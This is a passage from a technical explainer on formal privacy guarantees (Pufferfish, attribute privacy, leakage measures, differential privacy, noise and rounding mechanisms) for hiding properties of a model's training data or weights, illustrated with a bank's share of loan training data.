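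A declassified fact can also be whether a value passes a threshold, like "scores above 90%". *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) considers a program that moves a sum from a secret balance to a public one if the secret balance is large enough. An observer of the public balance learns whether the secret balance exceeded the sum, and the framework can be used to prove that the observer learns nothing more.

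The loan release satisfies indistinguishability, since any two models with the same P produce the same view. It also satisfies an older condition, which Alvim attributes to Sutherland (1986), meant to protect the secrets themselves. That condition requires that no observation let the attacker rule out a possible secret, and both values of R remain possible after the release. Alvim objects that one secret can become far more likely than the rest without the others becoming impossible. Here, one value of R becomes four times as likely as the other.

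Any system that satisfies simulation also satisfies indistinguishability. If two models agree on P, the simulator receives the same input for both, so both real views match the same simulated view and therefore each other. The converse can fail when the simulator must be efficient. Suppose P is a fingerprint of the weights that is unique to each model, easy to compute, and infeasible to reverse. An API that printed all the weights would satisfy indistinguishability, because only M itself agrees with M on P. It would fail simulation, because no efficient simulator could recover the weights from the fingerprint. Simulation is the better test here, since the API would give an efficient adversary weights that it could not have computed from P.

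### Pufferfish and attribute privacy

Pufferfish privacy limits how far the view can shift the odds between two secrets. The provider first lists the secrets, which are possible facts it may want to hide, such as "the bank's share is large" and "the bank's share is small". It then chooses pairs of mutually exclusive secrets that the adversary must not be able to tell apart. Finally, it specifies a class of priors, Θ. Each prior is a probability distribution over the possible data, representing beliefs an adversary might hold before seeing anything.

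Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, state the condition as follows. For every prior θ in Θ, every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ that θ considers possible, and every set T of views,

Pr[View ∈ T | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[View ∈ T | sⱼ, θ] + δ

The number ε limits how much more likely a view can be under one secret than under the other, and δ allows a small probability of exceeding that limit. If δ is 0, seeing the view multiplies the odds between the two secrets by at most e^ε. If ε is also 0, the odds do not change. The next section covers when a useful answer can achieve that.

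In the loan example, a score above 90% is four times as likely if the share is large as if it is small, so the release satisfies the condition with ε = ln 4, or about 1.39. Seeing such a score raises the outsider's odds that the share is large from 1:1 to 4:1.

That figure assumes Θ contains only beliefs under which P agrees with R 80% of the time. Another outsider might believe that the two agree 99% of the time. Adding this belief to Θ raises the ratio to 99 and ε to about 4.6, even though the provider releases the same information. If Θ included certainty that P always equals R, no finite ε would be large enough.

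A narrow class of priors lets the provider release more accurate information. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to publish a department's average salary but hide whether more than two of the department's employees got a raise. More than two did in HR and IT, but not in PR and R&D. A stricter rule would make HR and IT each indistinguishable from both PR and R&D. Pufferfish requires only that HR and IT, averaged together using the prior's probabilities, look like PR and R&D averaged in the same way, which can take less noise. But it may not protect the secret from someone who already knows that the figure comes from either HR or PR, unless Θ includes that belief.

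Attribute privacy applies Pufferfish to the properties of a dataset. The training data can be represented as a table with a row for each record and a column for each attribute, including one that marks whether the record came from the bank. Dataset attribute privacy protects a function of a sensitive column, such as the percentage of rows marked "bank". The secrets are ranges of values, for example "below 10%" and "10% or more". Deleting the column before training isn't enough, because other columns may be correlated with it.

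Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings also define distributional attribute privacy, which protects a parameter of the population that the records come from. A hospital that wants to hide how many of its own patients have a disease, but not how common the disease is in general, needs the dataset version. The distributional version suits a company that wants to hide the make-up of the group its marketing targets. Neither covers the hidden width, which isn't a property of the data. The general Pufferfish approach could cover it, with different widths as the secrets and priors over models instead of datasets.

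### Leakage in bits

Leakage can also be expressed as a single number, averaged over all the views the adversary might get. One such number is the mutual information between R and the view. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(R) = −Σ Pr(r) log₂ Pr(r)

The sum runs over the possible values r of R. A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy when the adversary sees the view:

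I(R; View) = H(R) − H(R | View)

In the loan example, the outsider ends up 80% sure of one value of R, whichever value P has. The remaining entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.722 bits, so the release leaks 0.278 bits.

The other common number, min-entropy leakage, compares the adversary's chances of guessing R in one try:

log₂(probability of a correct guess after the view ÷ probability before it)

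For the loan release this is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.678 bits. Alvim connects each measure to a kind of attack. Min-entropy applies to an adversary who gets one guess. Shannon entropy, the H in the formulas above, applies to one who can keep asking whether the secret lies in some set of values, and it gives a lower limit on the average number of questions that adversary needs.

The two measures can rank two systems in opposite orders, such as the loan release and an API that reveals R outright half the time and gives an uninformative reply the other half.

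| | Releases P | Reveals R half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing R | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.678 bits | 0.585 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.278 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Pufferfish ε (with δ = 0) | 1.39 | no finite value |

A provider that switched from the second API to releasing P would reduce the mutual information but make R easier to guess. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites this kind of reversal as a reason to distrust mutual information as a privacy measure. The paper instead uses the probability that an attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen tolerance. This suits numerical secrets such as the bank's share, where a guess off by one percentage point could do as much harm as an exact one.

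Guessing measures can also miss leakage that matters. Suppose the outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the share is large. A score above 90% raises this to 31%, but "small" is still the best guess whether the score is high or low. The chance of a correct guess stays at 90%, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, although the mutual information is about 0.105 bits. The zero is misleading if a well-founded suspicion would harm the bank.

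Any such number also needs a baseline. The loan example leaks 0.278 bits relative to what the outsider knew before the release, but nothing relative to what someone who already knows P could infer, since I(R; View | P) = 0. The conditional figure is the right measure when the aim is to reveal nothing beyond P. Nuradha and Goldfeld use a similar quantity in their version of Pufferfish, which limits the mutual information between the view and the secret given whatever is already public.

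### Why differential privacy doesn't hide a whole dataset's properties

Differential privacy is one of the most widely used privacy guarantees, and its condition looks much like the Pufferfish one. For every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set T of views,

Pr[View ∈ T | D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[View ∈ T | D′] + δ

It bounds the influence of any single training record. The bank's share depends on a great many records at once.

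Suppose the training data has a million records, 300,000 of them from the bank. The provider publishes the number of bank records after adding random noise with an average size of 1. With a standard type of noise, this satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1, so it largely hides whether any one record came from the bank. But the published count is within 5 of the true one more than 99% of the time, so anyone can calculate that the bank supplied 30% of the records, almost always to within 0.0005 percentage points.

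Lin and colleagues make a similar point about publishing a histogram. A typical method adds zero-mean noise to each bar. This leaves the expected mean of the data unchanged, so an attacker can still estimate the mean.

Differential privacy extends to groups of k records, but ε then grows to kε. Lowering the bank's share from 30% to 20% would mean replacing 100,000 records. With an ε of 1 per record, the guarantee would allow a factor of e^100,000, which rules out nothing. A provider could get an ε of 1 for the whole group by choosing an ε of 0.00001 per record, but the noise in the count would then average 100,000 records, or 10 percentage points. That would obscure the share, but it would also make most other statistics about the data useless.

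Differential privacy is meant to let people learn about populations without exposing individuals. As Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings point out, it does not aim to protect information about the populations themselves. A differentially private study can still show that smoking is linked to lung disease, and readers will then raise their estimate of the risk to any smoker they know.

### What a complete statement specifies

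A complete guarantee for the company might read as follows. A customer may have unlimited computing power and any prior in the class Θ. The customer may send up to 10,000 prompts, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies, and sees the answer text, refusals, token counts and reply times. These observations will change the customer's odds of "share below 10%" against "share of 10% or more" by a factor of at most 1.5.

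The adversary's computing power is sometimes implicit in the mathematics. The Pufferfish condition covers every possible set of views, so it holds however long the adversary computes. Meng and Feigenbaum's weaker guarantee covers only efficient adversaries that follow the protocol while trying to learn from it.

Any guarantee about an attacker's beliefs must assume something about the attacker's prior knowledge. Lin and Kifer (2018), in *A Framework for Extracting Semantic Guarantees from Privacy Definitions*, study attackers with unlimited computing power who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They cite earlier proofs that, without assumptions about such attackers' priors, no release can both protect privacy and be useful. Simulation avoids this problem because it guarantees only that the view adds nothing to P, whatever the attacker already believes.

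Lin and Kifer also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm that produced the release, but not the random bits it used. Alvim retells an example from 1990 that shows why it matters who sees those bits. A program picks a random bit and shows it to an insider. The insider then enters a bit, and the program publishes whether the two bits match. Outsiders can't deduce what the insider entered because they don't know the random bit. But the insider can send them a secret message, one bit at a time, by choosing whether to match it.

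The number of queries and the list of observables are easy to leave out. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, examines this in retrieval systems, where a language model looks up documents in a private collection before it answers. The secret is the collection and not the model, but the guarantees have a familiar form. For every permitted way of choosing queries, every two neighbouring collections D and D′, and every set S of outcomes,

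Pr[O(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε(T) × Pr[O(D′) ∈ S] + δ(T)

Here O is everything the adversary observes over T queries. A paper that reports only "ε = 10" leaves open which collections count as neighbours, how ε grows with T, and what O includes.

Most of the systems Zhang surveys treat two collections as neighbours if they differ in one document. If a patient has twenty documents in a hospital's collection, the general conversion turns an ε of 10 into a limit of 200 for that patient.

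Some of the systems guarantee an ε for each answer. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 per answer, the simplest bound for 100 answers is ε = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, and Zhang calculates that even the best general bound is hardly any lower. Another system gives each document a privacy budget and stops using the document once the budget runs out. Yet another creates a synthetic collection once and answers every query from it, so its ε doesn't grow unless the system consults the original documents again. A reported ε of 10 can therefore cover a single answer, all the answers that use a given document, or every answer drawn from a synthetic collection.

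Even for a single answer, an ε of 10 allows a view to be 22,000 times as likely under one collection as under its neighbour. An attacker who started out 50% certain that a document was in the collection could become 99.995% certain. In tests of two systems at this setting, attackers did about as well as chance at detecting whether a document was in the collection. Zhang regards this as evidence about those systems and attacks rather than about the guarantee, which would have allowed far more successful attacks.

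A guarantee proved for the answers alone no longer holds if the system also shows its sources. Suppose it displays a document z whenever it uses it, and D′ is the collection without z. The probability of displaying z is zero with D′, so the inequality requires the probability with D to be at most e^ε · 0 + δ = δ. If the system always displays z for some query, δ must be at least 1, and with δ = 1 the inequality holds for any system, even one that publishes the whole collection. Choosing at random which documents to show doesn't help, because each could appear with a probability of at most δ, perhaps once in 10,000 queries. Zhang's alternatives include citations stripped of identifying text, which would need their own analysis.

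A guarantee of no leakage also depends on whether observers can pool what they see. In PPXGBoost, the cloud server holds the encrypted model, and the customer's app holds the keys for decrypting results, which would also decrypt the values in the encrypted trees. The guarantee protects the model from a server acting alone, but a server and a customer working together could read those values.

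## When can a useful answer leak nothing at all?

An answer leaks nothing about R to an unbounded adversary only if the adversary's view is statistically independent of R. Each possible view must have the same probability whatever the value of R:

Pr(View = v | R = r) = Pr(View = v), for every view v and every value r

If this holds, seeing the view doesn't change the adversary's beliefs about R. More computing power doesn't help, because the view contains no evidence about R. If the condition fails for even one view, that view makes some value of R more likely, and an unbounded adversary can work out which.

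*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) points out that the condition for zero leakage is the same under every measure that equals zero only when two variables are independent. These measures include mutual information but not min-entropy leakage, which can be zero even when an answer changes the odds of what the protected property is.

A provider could always satisfy the condition by giving the same reply for every model, but that reply would be useless. Whether a useful answer can satisfy it depends on how R relates to X, the fact about the model that a customer asks about.

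### Properties that don't affect the outputs

Some properties of a model don't affect its outputs. The toy model from earlier had four tokens, and one of its prompts gave the hidden vector (2, 3). Suppose the provider rotates that vector by 90 degrees, to (−3, 2), and rotates every row of W the same way.

| Token | Row of W | Rotated row | Logit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
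| Second | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 3 |
| Third | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 5 |
| Fourth | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 |

The rotation changes the weights but not the logits. This holds for every prompt and every rotation angle, because a logit depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotating both vectors together preserves these. If O is the rotation, W becomes WOᵀ and h becomes Oh. The new logits are WOᵀOh, which equals Wh because Oᵀ undoes O.

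A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles. For a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million numbers that an outsider cannot learn from any collection of logits. Fitting the ellipse described earlier lets an outsider recover W only up to a rotation.

The provider should choose the rotation at random so that the outputs are fully independent of it. Otherwise, the training method might tend to give certain kinds of model certain orientations, and an outsider who recognised the kind of model from its answers could guess its orientation.

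Even more may be hidden below the last layer. In a June 2026 note, Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, analyses a small network with a hidden width of 64. The network's inputs all lie in an 8-dimensional subspace and pass through a block of 32 neurons. Each neuron has 64 incoming weights, for a total of 2,048. Because the inputs have no component in 56 of the 64 directions, 32 × 56 = 1,792 of those numbers can change without affecting any output.

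The outputs don't determine the number of neurons either. Khilar added two neurons with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. Their contributions cancelled, so the network had 34 neurons but the same outputs as before.

Some facts about the block were still visible. The outputs spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface of only about 8 dimensions. An outsider could measure both numbers and infer that the block contained a nonlinear layer with a narrow input.

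These results may not carry over to large models. The figure of 1,792 depends on the narrow inputs. If the inputs used all 64 directions, none of the 2,048 weights would be free in this way. Khilar leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for realistic architectures. Rounding also made the logits of the altered networks differ by around 10⁻¹⁴, so an adversary who received every digit might be able to tell the networks apart. Timing the replies might also reveal extra neurons, if there were enough to slow the model down.

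Most properties that a company wants to hide affect the outputs. The bank's records, for example, changed weights that the model uses whenever it answers a question about loans.

### Coarser answers that are independent of R

Suppose the company grades its model on loan questions. The grade X is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), and an outsider considers the three equally likely. R is 1 if the bank's share of the training data is large. The probability that R is 1 is 0.2 for a low grade, 0.5 for a medium grade and 0.8 for a high grade, which averages to 0.5. Publishing the grade would leak 0.185 bits about R.

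The company could instead answer only the question "Is the grade medium?" If the answer is yes, the probability that the share is large is 0.5. If the answer is no, the grade is equally likely to be low or high, so the probability is (0.2 + 0.8)/2, which is also 0.5. The answer therefore leaks nothing about R. It still conveys 0.918 of the 1.585 bits the full grade would convey about itself.

The most the company can safely reveal is whether the grade is medium. After any safe reply, low and high must be equally likely, or the probability of a large share would move away from 0.5. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, show how to find this maximum for any such problem with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

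But a customer who wants to know whether the model is good or bad at loan questions learns nothing from the safe answer. The 0.918 bits measure how much information the answer gives about the grade, not whether it is the information the customer needs. Lin and colleagues make a similar criticism of measuring usefulness in bits, because an arbitrarily scrambled copy of the data scores as high as the original.

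There is a general test for whether a safe and useful answer exists. For each value x of the fact X, list the probabilities of the possible values of R. In the example, the lists for R = 1 and R = 0 are (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2). A reply computed from X can be both useful and independent of R if and only if these lists are linearly dependent. In other words, there must be numbers v(x), not all zero, such that

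Σ v(x) Pr(R = r | X = x) = 0, for every value r

where the sum runs over the values of X. Here v = (1, −2, 1) works, because 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0 and 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.

Rassouli and Gündüz credit this result to Berger and Yeung's *Multiterminal source encoding with encoder breakdown* (1989), a paper about encoding data from two related sources. In *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015), Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues call the relationship weak independence.

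The proof in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* shows how to construct a safe answer. Dividing each v(x) by the probability of x gives f(x), which averages zero whatever the value of R. The reply is then "A" with probability ½ − εf(x) and "B" otherwise, where ε is small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. In the example, the company could reply "A" every time for medium grades and a quarter of the time for low and high grades. The reply is then "A" half the time, whether the bank's share is large or small. This reply conveys 0.459 bits about the grade, half as much as the best safe answer. However, the method works whenever the lists are dependent.

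Conversely, a safe and useful reply changes the outsider's probabilities for X without changing those for R, and the changes for X are a suitable set of numbers v(x).

If X has more possible values than R, the lists must be dependent. A yes-or-no secret therefore can't rule out every useful answer to a question with three or more possible answers. The safe answer may have to be partly random, though, as in an example from Rassouli and Gündüz with four values:

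| X | Probability of X | Probability that R = 1 | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 90.7% | 0% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Whichever reply an outsider sees, the probability that R = 1 stays at 46.25%. The replies convey 0.906 of the 1.75 bits in X. Here, merging the four values into groups is not safe without randomness, because no group's average probability that R = 1 is exactly 46.25%. The guarantee covers only one reply, so if a customer could ask again and get a fresh random reply, the replies together could leak R.

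### When no useful answer is safe

If X has only two values and is correlated with R, every useful answer computed from X leaks. Suppose, for example, that X is 1 if the model passes a test and 0 if it fails, and that the probability that R = 1 is 0.8 for models that pass and 0.2 for models that fail.

Let p be the outsider's probability that the model passed, before any reply. The probability that R = 1 is then

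0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.2 + 0.6p

Let p and q be the outsider's probabilities that the model passed, before and after a reply. The probability that R = 1 is then 0.2 + 0.6p before the reply and 0.2 + 0.6q after it. If the reply is safe, these two values are equal, so q = p, and the outsider learns nothing about whether the model passed. The proof also covers random replies, and it works for any two unequal probabilities in place of 0.2 and 0.8.

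This applies to pass-or-fail certificates. If passing is at all correlated with R, no amount of noise will make the result both informative and perfectly safe.

The proof assumes that the provider computes its reply from X alone. A provider that also consults R can sometimes do better. Suppose passing and failing are equally likely, and the provider reports results as follows:

- If the bank's share is large, it reports a pass for 62.5% of the models that passed and for none that failed.
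- If the share is small, it reports a pass for every model that passed and for 37.5% of those that failed.

Whatever the value of R, the provider reports a pass half the time, so the report is independent of R. The report is correct 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. But the provider has to misreport 30% of results, so it couldn't attach a proof that each report is true.

Rassouli and Gündüz prove that a safe and useful reply of this kind exists unless R completely determines X. The parameter range on the EU's form, described earlier, is an exception because the exact parameter count determines it.

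Measurements on a continuous scale can be harder to release safely. Suppose the bank's share and the model's score on loan questions are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve). Rassouli and Gündüz prove that any useful reply computed from the score alone, however coarse, reveals something about the share. A provider that also uses the share could publish how far the score lies above or below the value expected for that share. This difference is independent of the share and, with a correlation of 0.8, conveys about 0.32 bits about the score.

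Some useful answers can't meet even the much weaker standard that nobody can work out the secret exactly. Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design*, study databases instead of models. In their example, one agency holds patients' treatments, another holds their ages, and the two publish their data separately. Researchers want to know which treatments go with which ages. The paper shows that if the agencies use no randomness, published data that always gives the exact answer must also reveal which patients had which treatments.

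### What the outsider already knows

Whether an answer is safe depends on what the outsider believes beforehand. The question "Is the grade medium?" was safe because the outsider considered the three grades equally likely and put the probability of a large share at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three grades respectively. If either assumption changes, the same answer can leak information.

| Outsider's beliefs | Share is large, before the reply | After "yes" | After "no" |
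|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Low, medium and high have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| A high grade indicates a large share with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 43% | 50% | 40% |

The company can't fix this by finding another useful answer that is safe for both outsiders in the first two rows. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities of giving a particular reply when the grade is low, medium and high. Independence requires a₁ = a₃ for the first outsider and 2a₁ + a₂ = 3a₃ for the second. Together these make all three probabilities equal, so the reply reveals nothing about the grade.

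The theorem in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* assumes that both sides know the exact joint distribution of X and R and that the outsider has no other information about R. A company would have to estimate that distribution, perhaps from a handful of its own models, and small errors would cause a small amount of leakage. The random rotation is more robust because the provider creates the randomness and knows its distribution exactly.

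Outside information can also make a harmless answer revealing. Suppose the company publishes that it trained its model on 10 million records. Nobody can work out the bank's share from this total alone, but an outsider who has read in the bank's annual report that it supplied 3 million records can calculate that the share is 30%.

The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor generalized this problem. A useful release tells people something they couldn't have predicted, and that unpredictable part can act as a key to a secret.

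The random reply from the recipe above shows how. It is "A" half the time, whatever the bank's share. Suppose an insider who knows both the share and the coming reply tells an outsider either "The share is large if the reply is A and small if it is B" or the reverse, whichever is true. The hint alone reveals nothing about the share, because the outsider can't predict the reply. The reply alone reveals nothing either, but the two together reveal whether the share is large.

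The argument rules out any promise that a useful release will leak nothing about R no matter what outsiders already know. It applies even to the random rotation, since an insider could describe the rotation in terms of outputs that the outsider hasn't yet seen. But the argument doesn't show that anyone has such information, so a provider can still give a guarantee for a stated set of outsiders' beliefs. A provider can also still promise to reveal nothing beyond P, because that promise doesn't depend on what outsiders believe.

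The size of the release also limits how much can leak. If a hint reveals nothing by itself, combining it with a reply of "A" or "B" can reveal at most one bit of a secret on average. An API that returns thousands of tokens could reveal far more.

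## How much protection do noise and coarser answers give?

Most useful answers leak some information about R, so a provider can usually only limit the leak. It can add random noise to an answer or make the answer coarser, for example by rounding it. Both methods make the answer less accurate.

### Noise on a single statistic

Suppose a model scores 0.92 on loan questions if the bank's share of the training data is large and 0.90 if it is small. An outsider who considers the two equally likely could read R straight off the exact score. The company therefore publishes the score plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which gives a noise value z a probability density proportional to

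e^(−|z|/s)

The scale s is the average size of the noise, here 0.02. The outsider can still compare how likely the published number is under each value of R.

| Published score | Probability that the share is large |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 26.9% |
| 0.90 | 26.9% |
| 0.91 | 50% |
| 0.915 | 62.2% |
| 0.92 | 73.1% |
| 0.97 | 73.1% |

Any released number of 0.92 or above is e^(0.02/0.02), or about 2.72, times as likely if the share is large as if it isn't. Even an unusual value like 0.97 therefore can't raise the outsider's belief above 73.1%. The release satisfies the Pufferfish condition with ε = 1. In general, ε is the shift caused by R divided by the noise scale. A noise scale of 0.2 would give an ε of 0.1 and keep the belief below 52.5%, but customers would learn very little from a score that is typically off by 0.2.

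If the company publishes five scores, each with fresh noise, the ratios multiply. The odds can grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which raises a belief of 50% to 99.3%. If the share is large, this worst case happens whenever all five noise values are positive, which is 1 time in 32.

The multiplication works because R determines the exact score. If the outsider supposes the share is large, the score must be 0.92, and the five answers differ only by independent noise. Real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to R. This variation can reduce the noise a provider needs to add, but it also makes repeated answers harder to analyse.

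### Matching the noise to the secret

Zhang and colleagues, whose definitions of attribute privacy appeared earlier, describe three ways to choose the noise. One, the Wasserstein mechanism, is an existing method that works for any Pufferfish guarantee. It is often too slow, so they designed the other two.

| Mechanism | Main assumption | Noise | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | None beyond the class of priors | Laplace, scale W/ε | Usually not |
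| Gaussian | The statistic is normally distributed once the secret is known | Normal, reduced by the statistic's own variation | Yes |
| Markov quilt | A known network of dependencies between attributes | Laplace, often zero for distant attributes | Yes |

In the Wasserstein mechanism, W measures how far the secret can move the statistic. It is the farthest any probability must move to turn the statistic's distribution under one secret into its distribution under another. In the loan example, all the probability moves from 0.90 to 0.92, so W is 0.02 and the mechanism adds exactly the noise used above.

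W depends heavily on what the provider assumes about the data. Zhang and colleagues consider four people with two yes-or-no attributes. The data's owner publishes how many people have the first attribute and hides how many have the second. If the owner assumes that the chance of having the first attribute is between 40% and 60%, whether or not a person has the second, W is 1. It rises to 2 if the range is 30% to 70%, and to 4 if the range is 0% to 100%. A W of 4 gives as much noise as using differential privacy to hide all four people's records at once.

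Calculating W is easy for a single number and a few secrets, but a provider may have to compare exponentially many pairs of secrets. The provider can instead use an approximation that never underestimates W.

The Gaussian mechanism protects a property of the dataset itself. It requires the published statistic to follow a normal distribution with the same variance whatever the secret is. If Δ is the most that the secret can shift the statistic's average, the variance of the added noise is

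2 ln(1.25/δ) × (Δ/ε)² − (the statistic's own variance once the secret is known)

If this is negative, the mechanism adds no noise. With Δ = 0.02, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the total standard deviation has to be about 0.062. A score that already has a standard deviation of 0.05 for unrelated reasons needs added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.037, and a score with a standard deviation of 0.07 needs none. Zhang and colleagues also give a version for statistics that are only roughly normal, with a larger ε and δ to cover the approximation error.

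The Markov quilt mechanism protects a property of the population the data came from. It uses a network showing which attributes depend directly on others to search for a set of attributes, called the quilt, that separates the secret attribute from distant ones. In the paper's example, a school wants to publish how many students are taller than 5'6" but hide the distribution of family income. Gender separates income and test scores from height and weight. If income's influence on gender is small enough, the school can publish the exact count.

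The school's count becomes much less accurate if it includes only tall students who also scored above 1300 on the SAT, a university entrance test. The mechanism must then allow for every student's score changing at once, which could change the count by up to the number of students. In a school of 1,000 students with ε = 1, the noise would have a scale of 1,000.

The free release also depends on the strong assumption that the attributes are independent of one another once the population's parameters are known. Under this assumption, taller people could not tend to be heavier in a population with known distributions of height and weight.

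### Why repeated releases can break the guarantee

The natural variation that lets the Gaussian mechanism add less noise may not protect several answers together. Suppose the company publishes separate scores for mortgage questions and car-loan questions. A large share for the bank raises the average score on each from 0.90 to 0.92. But training also trades one skill for the other, so a model that scores 0.05 above average on mortgages scores 0.05 below average on car loans.

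If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.07, the company can publish either exact score alone under the mechanism with ε = 1. But if it publishes both, 0.97 for mortgages and 0.87 for car loans, an outsider can average them to get 0.92 and be certain that the share is large. If the guarantees had added up as the Laplace ones did, the outsider's belief could have risen only to about 88%, apart from the small allowance for δ.

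Even answers that leak nothing individually can fail together, as Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, show. One of their examples works for three banks that may each have supplied records. An outsider considers all eight combinations equally likely. In fact, the first and third banks supplied records and the second didn't. Each time someone asks, the API randomly gives one of two replies:

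- "The second bank differs from the first, and the third matches it."
- "The number of banks that supplied records is even."

After either reply alone, the probability that any particular bank supplied records is still 50%. The first reply leaves two possibilities, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no. The second rules out no-yes-no, so an outsider who gets both replies knows all three answers. Getting both replies takes three queries on average.

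Protecting more secrets wouldn't help, because the guarantee already covers each bank. Adding more beliefs to the class of priors may not help either. In another example from Bai and colleagues, the guarantee holds with a finite ε for a range of similar beliefs, yet three queries reveal the secret on average. A provider could add beliefs until the guarantees added up across queries, but some of those beliefs would be so unrealistic that protecting against them would make the answers useless.

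Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up only if the mechanisms also meet extra conditions. If the conditions must survive post-processing, they have to look like differential privacy. For every dataset D in which one secret is true, there must be a dataset D′ in which the other secret is true, such that for every reply v,

Pr(v | D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(v | D′)

The same D′ has to work for all the replies. In the bank example, no-yes-no is the only alternative to yes-no-yes that could produce the same comparison between banks, but it could never produce the reply "even". The noisy loan score passes because every model with a small share gives each published value with nearly the same probability as a model with a large share.

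To get guarantees that add up, Bai and colleagues start from a mechanism that is already differentially private and convert its ε:

Pufferfish ε = b × (differential-privacy ε) + a

Here b is the number of entries in the data that are closely tied to the secret, and a limits how much all the other entries together can reveal about it. If the secret is whether someone has an infectious disease, the close entries might be the records of five people in the same household. With a differential-privacy ε of 0.1 and an a of 0.3, the Pufferfish ε is 0.8. Three such releases have a combined ε of 1.8 instead of 2.4, because the provider counts a only once.

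The conversion also lets a provider choose a mechanism suited to the question. Bai and colleagues tested this on location check-ins from the app Foursquare. They asked for the three most visited types of place in each country while hiding where a user was at any one time. At ε = 1, their method correctly identified the most visited type 88.5% of the time, versus 46.4% for an older method that adds Laplace noise to every count. Allowing for errors of up to 20% in the assumed probabilities reduced these figures to 81.8% and 38.6%. At ε = 0.5, the same allowance cut the new method's accuracy from 79.0% to 42.4%.

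The conversion is much less useful for a property of a whole dataset. Suppose a million records come from a population in which the bank's share is either 30% or 20%. Each bank record is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so every record not counted in b can add ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to a. To keep the total ε at 1, the company could leave at most two records out of b. It would have to protect nearly all the records as one group, which, as explained earlier, takes so much noise that most statistics become useless.

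### Coarser answers

Rounding can protect R completely or not at all, depending on the possible scores. Scores of 0.90 and 0.92 both round to 0.9 at the nearest tenth, so the rounded score reveals nothing about the bank's share. If the two possible scores had been 0.94 and 0.96, they would have rounded to 0.9 and 1.0, and the rounded score would have revealed R exactly.

Lin and colleagues use a form of rounding to hide a summary statistic, such as an average, when a company shares data. They divide the statistic's possible range into equal bins and alter the data so that the statistic falls in the middle of its bin. Suppose the bank's average loan is $43,000 and an outsider considers every average from $0 to $100,000 equally likely. With bins of $10,000, the bank would add $2,000 to every loan in the shared dataset, raising the average to $45,000.

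An outsider who knows the method learns that the true average is between $40,000 and $50,000. The chance of guessing it to within $1,000 is then 20%, up from 2% before the release. In general, with a tolerance of t and bins of width w, the chance is at most 2t/w, and the average shifts by at most w/2, which is $5,000 here. Lin and colleagues prove that any method that keeps the chance down to 20% must distort some datasets by more than $4,000, so their method is close to the best possible.

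This guarantee is quite different from a Pufferfish one. The release rules out an average of $57,000, so no finite ε covers the pair "$43,000" and "$57,000". But it doesn't help an outsider tell $43,000 from $47,000. This may be enough for a bank that only needs to hide its exact average, but not for one that needs to hide whether the average is above $50,000.

Because the method uses no randomness, repeating the same release gives the outsider nothing new, but changing the bins reveals more. If the bank later used bins that started at $5,000, the outsider would learn that the average was also between $35,000 and $45,000. Together the two releases would narrow it to between $40,000 and $45,000 and double the chance of a close guess to 40%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general guarantee for repeated releases.

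Tests of the method used the daily views of 117,277 Wikipedia pages, with the mean hidden, and home internet traffic in the United States, with the 95th percentile hidden. Protection was measured by how far the released statistic was from the true one, and distortion by how far the released data was from the original. On the Wikipedia data, binning reached the theoretical limit for this trade-off. On the traffic data, it generally did better than three noise-based methods, even though the traffic didn't follow the distribution the bins were designed for. A few runs of a differentially private method beat it there, which the paper attributes to lucky noise.

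Two of the rival methods did badly because they added independent noise to every record, and such noise largely cancels out when averaged over 117,277 pages. Noise with a standard deviation of 342 views per page would change the overall mean by only about one view. One of these methods adapted the Gaussian mechanism, which Zhang and colleagues designed for adding noise to a single published statistic, so its poor result is little evidence of how well the mechanism works for that use.

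### Defences for deployed models

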